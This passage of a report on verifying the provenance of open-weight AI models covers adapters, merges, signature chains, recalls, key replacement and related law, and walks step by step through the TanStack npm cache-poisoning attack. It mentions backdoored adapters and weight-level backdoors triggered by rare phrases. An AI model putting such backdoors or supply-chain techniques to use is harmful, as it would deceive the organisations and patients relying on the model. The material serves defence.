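Company B could also fine-tune without changing Lab A's files. In *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), the trainer keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices for each layer. The software adds the product of these matrices to the layer's weights. If a layer has 4,096 by 4,096 weights and the matrices are eight numbers wide, B trains 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. B saves the trained matrices in a small separate file, called an *adapter*.

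If B publishes only the adapter, D can download Lab A's original model, verify Lab A's signature on it, verify B's signature on the adapter, and load the two together. This is the only method here that keeps Lab A's signature usable after fine-tuning, and it also shows D exactly which numbers B added. It doesn't show that they are harmless, since an adapter can contain a backdoor.

The adapter has to name its base model, preferably by digest. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) calls for such a cryptographic link. Names alone are unreliable. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) reports two simple checks on 80 randomly chosen public adapters, testing whether the base model was the right one and whether the adapter changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only six adapters passed. Of those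 that loaded, two thirds had a mismatched base model. One "code" adapter did practically nothing, and another, offered for Llama 3.1, had been trained on Llama 3.

D loses part of this advantage when it needs a small model. If C quantises Lab A's original, Lab A's signature fails again, and D needs a manifest from C for that step. B's adapter would then run on weights slightly different from those B tested it with, so D would have to test the combination.

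### Merged models

A *merge* combines the changes from several fine-tuned models or adapters into one set of weights, often by adding them up. One defective adapter can make the merged model much worse. When Aharon and colleagues merged a set of adapters that included the adapter for the wrong Llama version, the model's score on a school mathematics test fell by 21.7 percentage points. Without the two defective adapters, it fell by 9.2 points. They attribute almost all of the difference to the wrong base model.

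Merging needs no training, so repeating a merge takes far less compute than repeating a fine-tuning job. The producer should sign a manifest that lists the digest of every ingredient model, the weight given to each in the merge, and the software version. If the method drops some of the changes at random, the manifest should also include the random seed. An outsider could then try to rebuild the merged model, as with a quantised one. It is still unclear whether the files would match byte for byte across different machines, because Aharon and colleagues compared test scores, not files. D would also have to follow a separate chain for each ingredient model.

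### Joining the steps together

In *signature chaining*, each producer's signed statement includes the digest of the model it started from. C's manifest contains the digest of B's model, B's provenance contains the digest of Lab A's model, and D follows these digests back to the start of the chain. CoSAI adds that a company in the middle of the chain can verify the statements it receives and include their contents in its own.

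D has to hash only the files it will run. The other links in the chain are short signed statements, which take almost no time to check. Spoczynski and Melara worry that verification becomes a bottleneck when dozens of parties have signed, which is a fair concern for a company that handles every version but less so for D.

As in Sharif's chain of records, a reference proves little by itself, since B can name Lab A's model but start from another. D can detect a false reference in C's step by rebuilding the file, but checking B's step requires an audit, a separate adapter or hardware attestation. Hardware attestation lets B keep its texts secret, but B has to set it up before training begins, so it cannot help with a model that already exists. Spoczynski and Melara also propose hashing models on the graphics processor that runs them. The hashing works today, but the attestation in their design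 depends on later Intel hardware.

Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, propose a more general way of combining evidence. Each component of a system has its own proof, and a proof for two groups of components follows from the proofs for each:

A(S₁ ∪ S₂) = A(S₁) ⊕ A(S₂)

Here A(S) is the proof for a set of components S, and ⊕ is the method of combining proofs. This method could be a Merkle tree with sorted entries, an *accumulator* (which condenses any number of components into one fixed-size value) or a *multi-signature* (which merges several parties' signatures into one). If B later added a second adapter, it could combine the new adapter's proof with the existing one without starting again.

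This approach has a drawback for derived models because Sun and Evans require the proof to be the same whatever the order of the components. That is useful for a list of parts, but order matters in a model's history. A combined proof could show that Lab A's weights, B's model and C's file are all on the list without showing that each came from the one before. B and C would still have to sign statements about that, and those statements already form a chain. The paper presents a formal framework and does not test it on a series of derived models. With only three producers, D would gain little from compressing the proofs.

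### When one link is unsigned

Many real chains will have a gap, because a volunteer didn't sign or a company has closed. What D can still establish depends on where the gap is:

| Unsigned link | What Hospital D can still do | What it cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's original | Compare the base digest in B's statement with the files on Lab A's page | Whether Lab A really released those files |
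| Company B's model | Rebuild C's file from the copy of B's model on Hub H | Who fine-tuned that copy, and from which model |
| Volunteer C's file | Rebuild it from B's signed model, or quantise that model itself | Who made the file, which hardly matters if it matches |

A missing signature from C does the least harm. llama.cpp can quantise on an ordinary processor, so D could quantise B's signed model itself and sign the result with the hospital's key. A missing signature from B is much worse. Lab A's signature covers only the weights before fine-tuning, and C's covers only what happened afterwards, so nobody vouches for the fine-tuning even though both signatures are valid. D should then treat B's model as being of unknown origin, even if its page is labelled "based on Lab A".

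D can rely on the remaining links, as CoSAI recommends, but its software should not do so automatically, because an attacker could then get past the rules by deleting a statement. D should write each exception into its policy in advance, for one named model, and refuse any other model whose chain has a gap.

Researchers are also working on ways to recognise a model's ancestors from its weights alone, without a signature. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares patterns that training leaves in the weights, but warns that similarity alone does not prove descent, because independently trained models can share some of these patterns. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) checks whether the changes in a model's weights are consistent with the changes in its knowledge. If B had not signed its model, such a test could support the claim that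 the model came from Lab A's, but it would not show D what B had added. A version with a backdoor would also pass as a descendant.

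## When a trusted signer is compromised

Hospital D's policy relies on accepted signers signing only what they mean to release. On 11 May 2026 an attacker caused TanStack, an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries for websites, to sign malicious packages. TanStack's *Postmortem* lists 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, which reached npm within six minutes. They had valid signatures and provenance, and they came from the project's real release workflow on its main branch. A check of the branch name would have accepted all 84, though it would have exposed the counterfeit Red Hat packages that appeared three weeks later.

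### How the attacker obtained valid signatures

The attacker did not need a maintainer's password. The whole team used two-factor login, as Strobes Security's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) points out, but the attack went through the project's automated jobs:

1. The attacker copied the project on GitHub and proposed a change to it. GitHub normally holds back a newcomer's jobs until a maintainer approves them. One TanStack workflow, which measured the size of packages, used a trigger that skips this approval, and it ran the newcomer's code.
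2. That code planted files in the *build cache*, a store of downloaded libraries that later jobs reuse to save time. GitHub shared this cache with the release workflow. The attacker then emptied and closed the proposal, but the planted files stayed.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated, harmless change. The release workflow started and loaded the planted files.
4. The planted program took the identity token that GitHub had created for the job and used it to publish directly to npm.

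A second harmless merge started another run, which loaded the same cache and published a second infected version of each package.

| Control | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of newcomers' jobs | Bypassed | The trigger did not require it |
| Protection of the main branch | Passed | The malicious code never entered that branch |
| npm's trusted publishing | Passed | The token belonged to the registered workflow |
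| Signature and certificate | Passed | Sigstore issued the certificate to a genuine identity |
| Repository, workflow and branch in the provenance | Passed | All three were the real ones |
| The project's own tests | Failed | The planted program published without using the step that the tests guard |

According to TanStack, the attacker who compromised 42 of its npm packages only combined techniques that others had already published, and copied one script along with the comment crediting its author. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) nevertheless calls the attack sophisticated.

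The malware was a *worm*, a program that spreads by itself. It stole passwords and keys from computers that installed an infected package, then published infected versions of other packages that the victims maintained. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages. Some were in the namespace of Mistral AI, the French model developer, but these were client libraries, not model weights.

Mistral (2026) found that the worm had reached a developer's device but not the company's infrastructure. Mistral's infected npm packages did not work because they referred to a missing file, but its infected Python release started stealing credentials as soon as a program on Linux imported it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) notes that Mistral's code repository had no tag, commit or workflow run for that release. A consumer that required provenance from the repository would therefore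 have refused the release, but would have accepted TanStack's packages under the same rule.

### Did level 3 fail?

*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026), one of the first reports, described the packages as having valid provenance at SLSA build level 3, as did several other reports. If they were right, the highest build level had failed at its main task, which is to stop one build from tampering with another.

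The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the build level was too low, because npm's built-in provenance meets only level 2. The TanStack attacker broke all three isolation rules that level 3 adds.

SLSA is right about the label. Kurmi reproduces one of the malicious attestations, which gives the repository, workflow, branch and builder but no level. The provenance format has no field for one, so consumers have to decide which level each builder deserves. The builder here was a GitHub-hosted machine. Its name identifies where the job ran, but not how well GitHub separated it from other jobs.

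TanStack writes that the researcher Adnan Khan documented this kind of cache poisoning in 2024, so anyone comparing GitHub's shared cache with the level 3 rules could have seen the problem two years before the attack. This weakens the objection that a level defined by what must be impossible can never fail, since any successful attack proves that the platform had not reached it.

SLSA's claim that a level 3 platform would have prevented the attack needs qualifying. If GitHub had isolated every job's cache, the planted files would never have reached the release workflow. But GitHub's current route to level 3, the shared workflow, is narrower. As TanStack explains, any code running in the release workflow could obtain a token that npm accepts. If TanStack had used a shared workflow for its build and left its other jobs unchanged, malware in a test job with permission to obtain a token could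 still have published packages with level 2 provenance. Only consumers who insisted on the shared workflow as the builder would have refused them.

SLSA concedes that with this arrangement the trust root "moves rather than disappears", since whoever controls the shared workflow could corrupt the builds of every project that calls it. It adds that its levels do not cover unsafe triggers like TanStack's, and that no attestation policy can help once an attacker's code is running inside the trusted build.

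Hospital D's policy should name a specific builder whose isolation somebody has examined, because requiring only "valid SLSA provenance" is too weak.

### What each defence would have caught

Defences that work against one of these attacks can be useless against the other:

| Defence | TanStack's packages | Mistral's Python release | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated builder that the consumer insists on | Caught | Caught | Malicious source code, or a dishonest builder |
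| Evidence of source review | Missed | Caught | Changes that reviewers wrongly approve |
| Alert on releases from failed runs | Caught, but after publication | Missed, as there was no run | Malware that breaks no tests |
| Independent rebuilder | Caught | Caught | Malicious source code, or a fault that both builders share |
| Several identity checks | Caught only if one was out of the job's reach | Caught unless the thief could pass them all | A person who approves the wrong file |

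SLSA recommends complementing build provenance with evidence of source review. This would have worked against the counterfeit Red Hat workflow, which nobody had reviewed, but not at TanStack, because both infected runs there started from harmless changes that a maintainer had merged into the main branch.

npm received the first packages at 19:20:39 UTC, and the run failed eight seconds later because the malware had broken the tests. Publishing from a failed run is a clear sign of trouble, as SLSA points out, so an alert would have flagged the attack quickly. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50. It considers the broken tests lucky, because a more careful attacker could have kept publishing for hours.

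An independent *rebuilder* would not have had TanStack's poisoned cache on its machines, so if the builds were reproducible, its packages would have been obviously different from the infected ones. Kurmi compared one infected package with a clean earlier version and found that the infected one had 124 files instead of 101 and was 3.7 times as large when unpacked.

This defence is not available for Lab A's training. If an attacker used Lab A's own cluster to train a backdoored model, isolation and alerts might still help, but D would have no second copy to compare.

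### Two builders on one cloud

How much a second builder adds depends on what the two have in common. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any one builder in a year, and that D accepts a file only if two builders produced the same bytes. If the two fail independently, the chance that the attacker compromises both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times better than relying on one.

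Now suppose that both run on the same cloud service, and that a break-in there would give the attacker both builders at once. Let *c* be the chance of that break-in and *q* the chance of compromising a builder in some other way. The chance of losing both is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*².

To keep the total risk for each builder at 1%, *q* has to be (0.01 − *c*) / (1 − *c*). This gives:

| Chance of a shared break-in | Chance of losing both builders | Improvement over one builder |
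|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 0.108% | 9 times |
| 0.5% | 0.503% | 2 times |
| 1% | 1% | None |

A shared risk of one in a thousand is enough to remove most of the benefit. TanStack's two infected runs belong at the bottom of this table because both loaded the same poisoned cache, even though they started from different changes. The second run therefore could not have exposed the first.

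Builders can also share a compiler, a software library or an identity provider. If a hospital association and a university both rebuilt Volunteer C's file with the same doctored release of llama.cpp, their copies would match and both would be wrong. Using different compilers would remove that risk, but Liu and Tsai's experiments showed that a different compiler setting can change the quantised bytes. Different organisations in different places can therefore rebuild a quantised model, but they need nearly the same software to get matching copies, so somebody has to examine that software separately.

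### Several identity checks for one signature

*Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias, 2024) applies independent checks to the signer. Its system, DiVerify, adds evidence to a signature about the conditions in which it was made. The system is designed to protect consumers even if an attacker has stolen a login, taken over an identity provider or tampered with the signing tool.

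DiVerify has three trust levels. The lowest requires only an identity, such as a GitHub account. The middle level also requires proof that the signer holds a particular device, such as a hardware security key. The highest also requires evidence about the computer used to sign. All the evidence must concern the same person and the same signing session, so a thief can't combine an old login token with a fresh proof from a device. If a policy requires claims from *k* different providers and the attacker controls fewer than *k*, at least one claim must come from a provider the attacker doesn't control.

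To detect a doctored tool, DiVerify moves the signing into a trusted execution environment and uses hardware attestation to show which program ran there. The mode that fits most easily into Sigstore leaves this out. Okafor and colleagues measured three modes across the trust levels:

| Mode | Time to sign | Time to verify | Change in storage | Stops a doctored signing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
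| Added to the normal Sigstore process | 42–71 ms | 45–190 ms | 0 to +4.8 KB | No |
| Certificate authority checks the hardware attestation | 374–392 ms | 80–220 ms | +23.7 to +28.5 KB | Yes |
| Consumer checks the hardware attestation | 143–149 ms | 218–353 ms | −4.1 to −2.9 KB | Yes |

The last mode saves space because it needs no certificate. These figures are averages of ten runs on a powerful server with local copies of Sigstore's services, so they exclude the delays of the public internet. Even if the overhead were several times larger, it would be negligible for a model that takes minutes to hash.

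It is less clear that DiVerify would have stopped the TanStack attack. The malware was running inside the job entitled to GitHub's token, so it could probably have obtained any other evidence the job could collect automatically. A security key that a maintainer has to touch would have blocked the attack, but it would also require a person to be present for every release.

Hardware attestation would not necessarily have helped either. In the prototype, an untrusted front end passes requests to the protected signing program. The attestation shows that this program is unaltered, but malware in the front end could presumably send it the wrong file to sign.

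The shared-cloud problem also applies here. Okafor and colleagues warn that two accounts linked to the same email address are not independent, because a thief who takes over the mailbox may get both. They leave it to whoever writes the policy to choose independent providers.

### Recalling a model without a contact list

If Lab A finds that somebody has signed a backdoored model in its name, it cannot phone Hospital D, because it does not know that D uses the model. It has to publish a warning where D will look. A recall could go like this:

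1. Somebody notices the bad release and tells Lab A.
2. Lab A shuts down the account or workflow that signed it, so that no more can follow.
3. It works out which digests are affected and signs a *withdrawal statement* for them.
4. It registers the statement in a transparency log, posts it on its website and reports the digests to public databases of security warnings.
5. Hub H removes the files.
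6. D's software fetches the new statements and compares their digests with those of the models it runs.
7. D stops the affected model, returns to the last version it trusts and searches for other copies.

The withdrawal statement could look like this, with invented values:

```
subject:        lab-a/base, version 3.1, root digest 6d0f…
status:         withdrawn
reason:         signed without Lab A's permission
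signed:         3 December 2026, 14:05 UTC
also affected:  every model derived from it
last good:      version 3, root digest e1a7…
```

D has to check the withdrawn digest against both the files it runs and the models they were derived from. Volunteer C's quantised file has its own digest, which Lab A has never seen and cannot list. D can connect that file to the withdrawn digest only through the chain of signed statements from C to Company B to Lab A, so it should keep those statements after accepting a model.

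Lab A also needs a separate key for withdrawals, which it keeps offline and announces in advance. Otherwise an intruder in the release workflow could withdraw a good model and recommend a malicious replacement. D can safely stop using a model when it receives a withdrawal, but it should run all the usual checks on the replacement. An attacker might also block withdrawals from reaching D. Lab A could guard against this by signing a short-lived list of withdrawals every day, even if nothing had changed, much as TUF's timestamp role does. If D stopped receiving fresh lists, it would know that something was wrong.

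About 30 minutes passed between the first malicious TanStack upload and the outside report, which listed 14 of the 42 packages. TanStack took another 70 minutes, until about 21:00, to confirm the full scope. It could not delete most of the packages, because npm does not let a publisher remove a package that others depend on. Instead, it had to mark them as deprecated and ask npm to take them down. TanStack says this adds hours.

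Registries can still remove malicious releases fairly quickly. Google Cloud reports that in a separate attack, malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million weekly downloads, were gone from npm within three hours. Mistral's infected Python release was on PyPI for about as long.

News of an attack can travel more slowly. OSV's *Malicious code in mistralai (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a database that software can search automatically, appeared at 05:49 UTC on 12 May, after the release was gone from PyPI. GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), which covers Mistral's npm packages, is dated 18 May, a week after the upload. Early lists can also be incomplete. Kurmi's list omitted version 2.2.2 of Mistral's main npm package, which Mistral later listed. D should therefore consult more than one source and keep checking for several days.

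Using TanStack's times as a guide, D's own routine makes the biggest difference:

| Stage | Connected hospital that checks hourly | Offline network with a weekly visit |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Lab A publishes the withdrawal | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| D receives it | Up to 1 hour | Up to 7 days |
| D stops the model | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total | Up to 4 hours | Up to 7 days and 3 hours |

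For a model, the first stage could be much longer. TanStack's malware was a large extra file that security companies' scanners could recognise. A backdoor in the weights that responds to one rare phrase could go unnoticed for months.

Removing the model from Hub H does not remove it from D's disks. Mistral tells users to check package caches, private mirrors and container images for the affected versions, and D would have to search the same places and its backups.

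If a bad release could run code, D also has to replace every password and key on the machine. The order matters because Strobes Security warns that this worm does further damage if a victim revokes a stolen token. Mistral's instructions are to clean the affected systems before replacing the secrets.

The consequences can last for months. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company's internal investigation ended on 27 May, 16 days after the attack. In September, The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) described another victim, the security company CrowdSec. Somebody had used a token linked to the attack to copy about 170 private repositories from a former employee's account.

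D can avoid much of this by waiting before it installs anything new. OpenAI, which the worm also reached, was introducing settings that refuse very recent packages. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the updated settings would have prevented the download, but the two affected employees' computers did not yet have them. A hospital that waited a week before loading a new model would lose little. If everyone waited, the attack might take longer to discover, but researchers examining new releases were the ones who raised the alarm about TanStack. Security fixes need an exception, since waiting leaves a known flaw open.

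### Replacing a stolen key

The worm also gained access to OpenAI code repositories that contained the certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. OpenAI found no sign that the certificates had been misused, but decided to replace them. It announced this on 13 May and planned to revoke the old macOS certificate on 12 June. Immediate revocation might have stopped users from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time.

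OpenAI could accept the delay because macOS has a second check. Apple also has to approve an app, through a process called *notarisation*, and OpenAI worked to block any new approvals under the old certificate. By default, macOS would then refuse a fake app even if it had a valid OpenAI signature.

Lab A's models have no such second check. If somebody stole its long-lived signing key, a month's grace would give the thief a month to sign models that Hospital D would accept. Lab A would do better to revoke the key at once and replace it as follows:

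1. It announces when the theft probably happened.
2. It creates a new key on a clean machine.
3. It publishes the new key by routes that the thief does not control, such as its website and the hospital association.
4. It signs the models still in use again.
5. D removes the old key from its policy and installs the new one.

In a routine replacement, the old key can sign the new one, and D's software can accept the change automatically. After a theft, the software can't rely on that signature, because the thief could also use the old key to sign a new one. TUF avoids this problem by having offline root keys authorise replacements for the keys in daily use.

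D can keep accepting signatures that the log recorded before the theft. A signature made with a bare key and no log entry has no reliable date, because the thief can write any date into a file. D then has to reject everything signed with that key until Lab A signs it again.

*Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) describes keyless signing as sparing developers the work of creating and distributing keys. Keyless signing also leaves no long-lived key to steal. But an attacker who controls the producer's account or workflow can keep obtaining new certificates, so the producer has to regain control of the account or workflow first.

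The expiry of a certificate does not cancel the signatures made with it. TanStack's malicious packages remain validly signed because they were signed while the certificates were valid. Revoking those certificates now would achieve nothing if consumers judge each signature by the date it was made. A consumer has to block the 84 malicious versions by digest or reject everything the workflow signed during the attack.

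The second method catches releases that nobody has listed yet. For TanStack, the period could run from 19:15, when the first infected run started, to 21:30, when the project cleared its caches. Any legitimate release from those hours would fail too, but the project could publish it again.

### Replacing the algorithms

A weakness in a signing algorithm could let an attacker forge signatures for every producer that uses it, whereas a thief has to steal each producer's key separately. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their joint statement of 5 December 2026 could be of this kind, but the companies are withholding the algorithms' names and their methods. Both have brought their own move to the post-quantum standards forward to the first half of 2027.

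If the findings do affect model signatures, producers have few alternatives ready, because neither the key options in version 1.1.1 of the OMS program nor Sigstore's keyless signing is post-quantum yet.

The new signatures are much larger. NIST has standardised ML-DSA, which relies on hard problems about grids of points called lattices, and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. Their sizes, without packaging, compare with today's common P-256 signatures as follows:

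| Algorithm | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 32 bytes | 17,088 bytes |

A keyless bundle contains several signatures, for example one on the statement, one on the certificate and one from each of the two logs. With ML-DSA-65, those four signatures and the signer's public key take up 4 × 3,309 + 1,952 = 15,188 bytes, compared with 320 bytes for P-256. The larger size is still negligible next to a model of many gigabytes.

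A log operator would notice the difference more. Storing just one signature and one public key for each of 100 million entries would take 526 gigabytes instead of about 13.

The order of the changes is a bigger obstacle than storage. Consumers' software has to recognise the new signatures before producers can rely on them. The trust root should be among the first to change, because anyone who could forge its signatures could replace all the keys below it. Sigstore's root keyholders use hardware tokens and may need new tokens. The certificate authority and the logs then have to change before keyless signing is post-quantum from end to end.

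During the transition, Lab A can sign each model with both an old and a new algorithm. This protects Hospital D only if D requires the new signature. If D accepted either one, an attacker who could forge the old signature would leave the new one out. D's policy therefore needs a date for each producer after which D refuses models with only an old signature.

Without waiting for OMS to support this, Lab A could sign the small manifest with separate post-quantum software and publish the signature next to model.sig. D would have to obtain and check the extra key by hand, as in a pairwise exchange, which is feasible for two or three producers.

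Models that D has already accepted are less urgent. D recorded their digests, and a forger cannot change that record, so D can keep running those models without relying on the old signature as long as the hash function is sound. A weakness in SHA-256 itself would be far more serious, because signatures, manifests and logs all depend on it. The joint statement neither rules out such a weakness nor suggests one. As a precaution, a producer could already add a digest from a second hash function to its in-toto statements, and D would have to require both to match.

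## What a contract between two parties adds

Lab A's signature shows who released the model files but doesn't oblige the lab to do anything afterwards. If Lab A discovers a backdoor in the model, it may publish a signed withdrawal or keep quiet, and Hospital D has no right to complain either way. A contract can create obligations that continue after release.

### What Company B could promise in writing

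Suppose D wants to rely on Company B's medical model for several years and buys support from B. A draft European standard for secure products includes a sample agreement between a manufacturer and its suppliers. Neag, in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, points out that such agreements presuppose an identifiable supplier, a defined support period, audit rights and duties to provide documents. An agreement between D and B could contain these clauses, with invented figures:

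| Clause | What B agrees to do | What D has without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell D within 24 hours of learning that a release is unsafe | Public warnings, if B publishes any and D finds them |
| Audit | Let an auditor repeat parts of the fine-tuning | B's own signed account of the job |
| Confidential evidence | Show D the list of medical texts and all test results | Whatever B chooses to publish |
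| Support | Correct serious faults for five years | The option of repairing the model itself |
| Liability | Pay for D's losses, up to €200,000 | The option of no longer trusting B |

The audit clause would allow a check like the one by Xia and colleagues, which B has little reason to arrange for a stranger. The evidence clause gives D access to unfavourable test results, which B would probably leave out of a public attestation.

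The liability clause may be worth less than it appears. If a faulty update cost D €1 million in staff time and record corrections, the cap would limit compensation to a fifth of that, and a bankrupt company might pay nothing.

Signatures make the contract easier to enforce. D and B can write the model's root digest into it, so both know which files the promises cover. If B later denied releasing a bad version, D could produce the signature and the log's receipt. The contract can also name the account or workflow that B will sign with, and require B to warn D before changing it. D then doesn't have to work out the right name from websites and lists.

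### Where the contract stops

If an intruder at Hub H alters B's chat template, only the digest check, not the contract, stops D from loading the altered file. B might also refuse to pay for the damage, because D ran a file that B never released.

The contract binds only D and B. B can promise to pass on Lab A's warnings, but Lab A may not send any. B could accept liability for faults in Lab A's weights, but it would be insuring something it can't inspect and would probably charge for the risk. A hosting company can likewise promise by contract to keep the service running and the patients' letters confidential, but it knows no more than D about how Lab A trained the model.

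D can't realistically make a contract with Volunteer C. D doesn't know C's legal name, and C earns nothing from the model and has no reason to accept liability for it. Neag, who advises OpenSSF on EU policy, warns against "phantom liability", where a document that a volunteer never signed makes the volunteer responsible for somebody else's product.

### Three arrangements compared

The federation column in this table assumes that somebody sets up a federation for model producers, with rules on admission and complaints.

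| | Public verification | Membership of a federation | Bilateral contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up effort | Install one public root and write a policy entry for each producer | Apply once, meet the entry rules and install the common root | Negotiate with each supplier separately |
| Reach | Anyone who signs, including Volunteer C | Members only | The two parties |
| Evidence | Whatever producers publish | The same, plus proof of membership and any trust marks | Also unpublished records, if the contract gives access |
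| Remedy | Stop using the model and distrust the signer | Complain to the federation, which may expel the member | Repair, compensation or termination, in court if necessary |
| Confidentiality | Low, since a public log can reveal who signed and when | Members may show evidence to the federation alone | High, if both sides agree to secrecy |
| Exit | Delete the policy entry | Leave, and find another way to check every member | Give notice, and perhaps pay a fee |

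The number of contracts grows as quickly as the number of pairwise keys, and a contract takes far longer to negotiate than a key takes to install. A hospital should therefore save contracts for the few suppliers from whom it needs a remedy or confidential evidence.

### What the law requires without a contract

The United States has replaced a general rule for government suppliers with individual contracts. Federal agencies previously had to get a *self-attestation* from software producers before using certain products (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). In this standard form, a company declared that it followed secure development practices. The White House budget office cancelled the requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director, Vought (2026), criticised "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" in *Adopting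 a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Each agency now sets its own rules. It may still ask for the form, and it may require a bill of materials by contract.

The form described a company's practices and was not tied to the digest of any file, so it could not have shown whether a particular model was genuine. An agency may now accept signed provenance as evidence, but the memorandum doesn't require it to.

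The EU is moving towards more general duties. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose text is on EUR-Lex, manufacturers of software and connected devices have to:

- take care that components from others, including free ones, do not make the product insecure
- deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter
- report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting to the authorities within 24 hours, with more detail within 72 hours
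- correct, withdraw or recall a product that doesn't comply

Manufacturers also have to inform affected users about exploited vulnerabilities, which partly replaces a notification clause. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and most of the others begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Orrick, a law firm, also summarises the European Commission's guidance of July 2026, which is not legally binding. Applied to the running example, the guidance suggests the following:

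| Party | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Lab A, which gives its weights away | Not a manufacturer, unless it makes money from them in some other way |
| Company B, if it charges for the model | Manufacturer |
| Company B, if the model is free and support is an optional extra | Not a manufacturer on that ground alone |
| Volunteer C, an individual who charges nothing | Outside the Act |
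| Hub H | Possibly a *steward*, an organisation with lighter duties |
| Hospital D, which only uses the model | No duties as a manufacturer |

D's support contract therefore does not automatically bring B under the Act, so D has to write the five-year support period into the contract itself. It is uncertain whether Hub H is a steward. A recital in Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024) shows that hosting software can count as the sustained support required of a steward, but a steward must also play a main role in keeping the software viable. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the Commission for not exempting organisations that give only incidental support.

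The table also assumes that open weights count as free and open-source software. Under the Act, the source code of such software must be openly shared, and its licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it. A model with public weights may not qualify if its training code is secret or its licence is restrictive.

A signed attestation can help a manufacturer show that it took care over a component, but it doesn't prove compliance. The Act's examples of due diligence are checking for the CE mark (the EU's conformity label), reviewing the history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases and running extra security tests. They don't include verifying a signature, though that would prove which file the manufacturer examined. Neag recommends public attestations tied to particular artifacts, such as those made with Sigstore, as evidence of due diligence. OpenSSF, Neag's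 own organisation, runs Sigstore's public service.

Article 25 of the Act lets the Commission create voluntary programmes for attesting the security of open-source software, but these do not exist yet. In June 2026 the Commission was still waiting for a consultant's report (European Commission, *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity*, 2026). Open-source groups disagree about the idea. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) presents the programmes as a way to reduce paperwork and bring projects long-term funding. Neag fears that manufacturers would press volunteers for assurances and that projects unable to pay for certification would look unreliable.

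Neag's objection is convincing when C, the volunteer, signs a statement that a file meets the Act's security requirements, because a manufacturer may treat that statement as a guarantee. The objection is much weaker when C's software automatically records which program and settings produced the file, because C is then only reporting facts that others can check.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to giving strangers a right to information. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to *downstream providers*, the organisations that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain what the model can and can't do, how to integrate it, and what kinds of data it was trained on. However, the Act exempts providers that publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is powerful enough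 to pose a *systemic risk*. Lab A may therefore owe D no documentation even if D builds the model into its own system. If Lab A did owe documentation, a signed attestation could tie it to one version of the model but would not supply anything it left out.

For high-risk systems, which include many medical ones, the AI Act will also require a written agreement between the system's provider and its component suppliers, though this duty does not apply yet. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so a company that built a diagnostic system on Lab A's free weights might need an agreement with Lab A. The Commission is preparing guidance on how the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act fit together, which in June it aimed to adopt by the end of 2026.

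A separate EU directive makes a manufacturer liable, even without proof of fault, if its defective product injures a patient. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It gives the right to compensation to the injured person, so D still needs a contract to have a clear right to recover its own costs.

### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes two companies that deal with the developers much as D deals with Lab A. Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company,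 has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them.

A signature from Alibaba could show Airbnb that its Qwen files are genuine, but it would not settle this dispute. Both sides agree that Qwen comes from Alibaba but disagree about whether an American company should use it.

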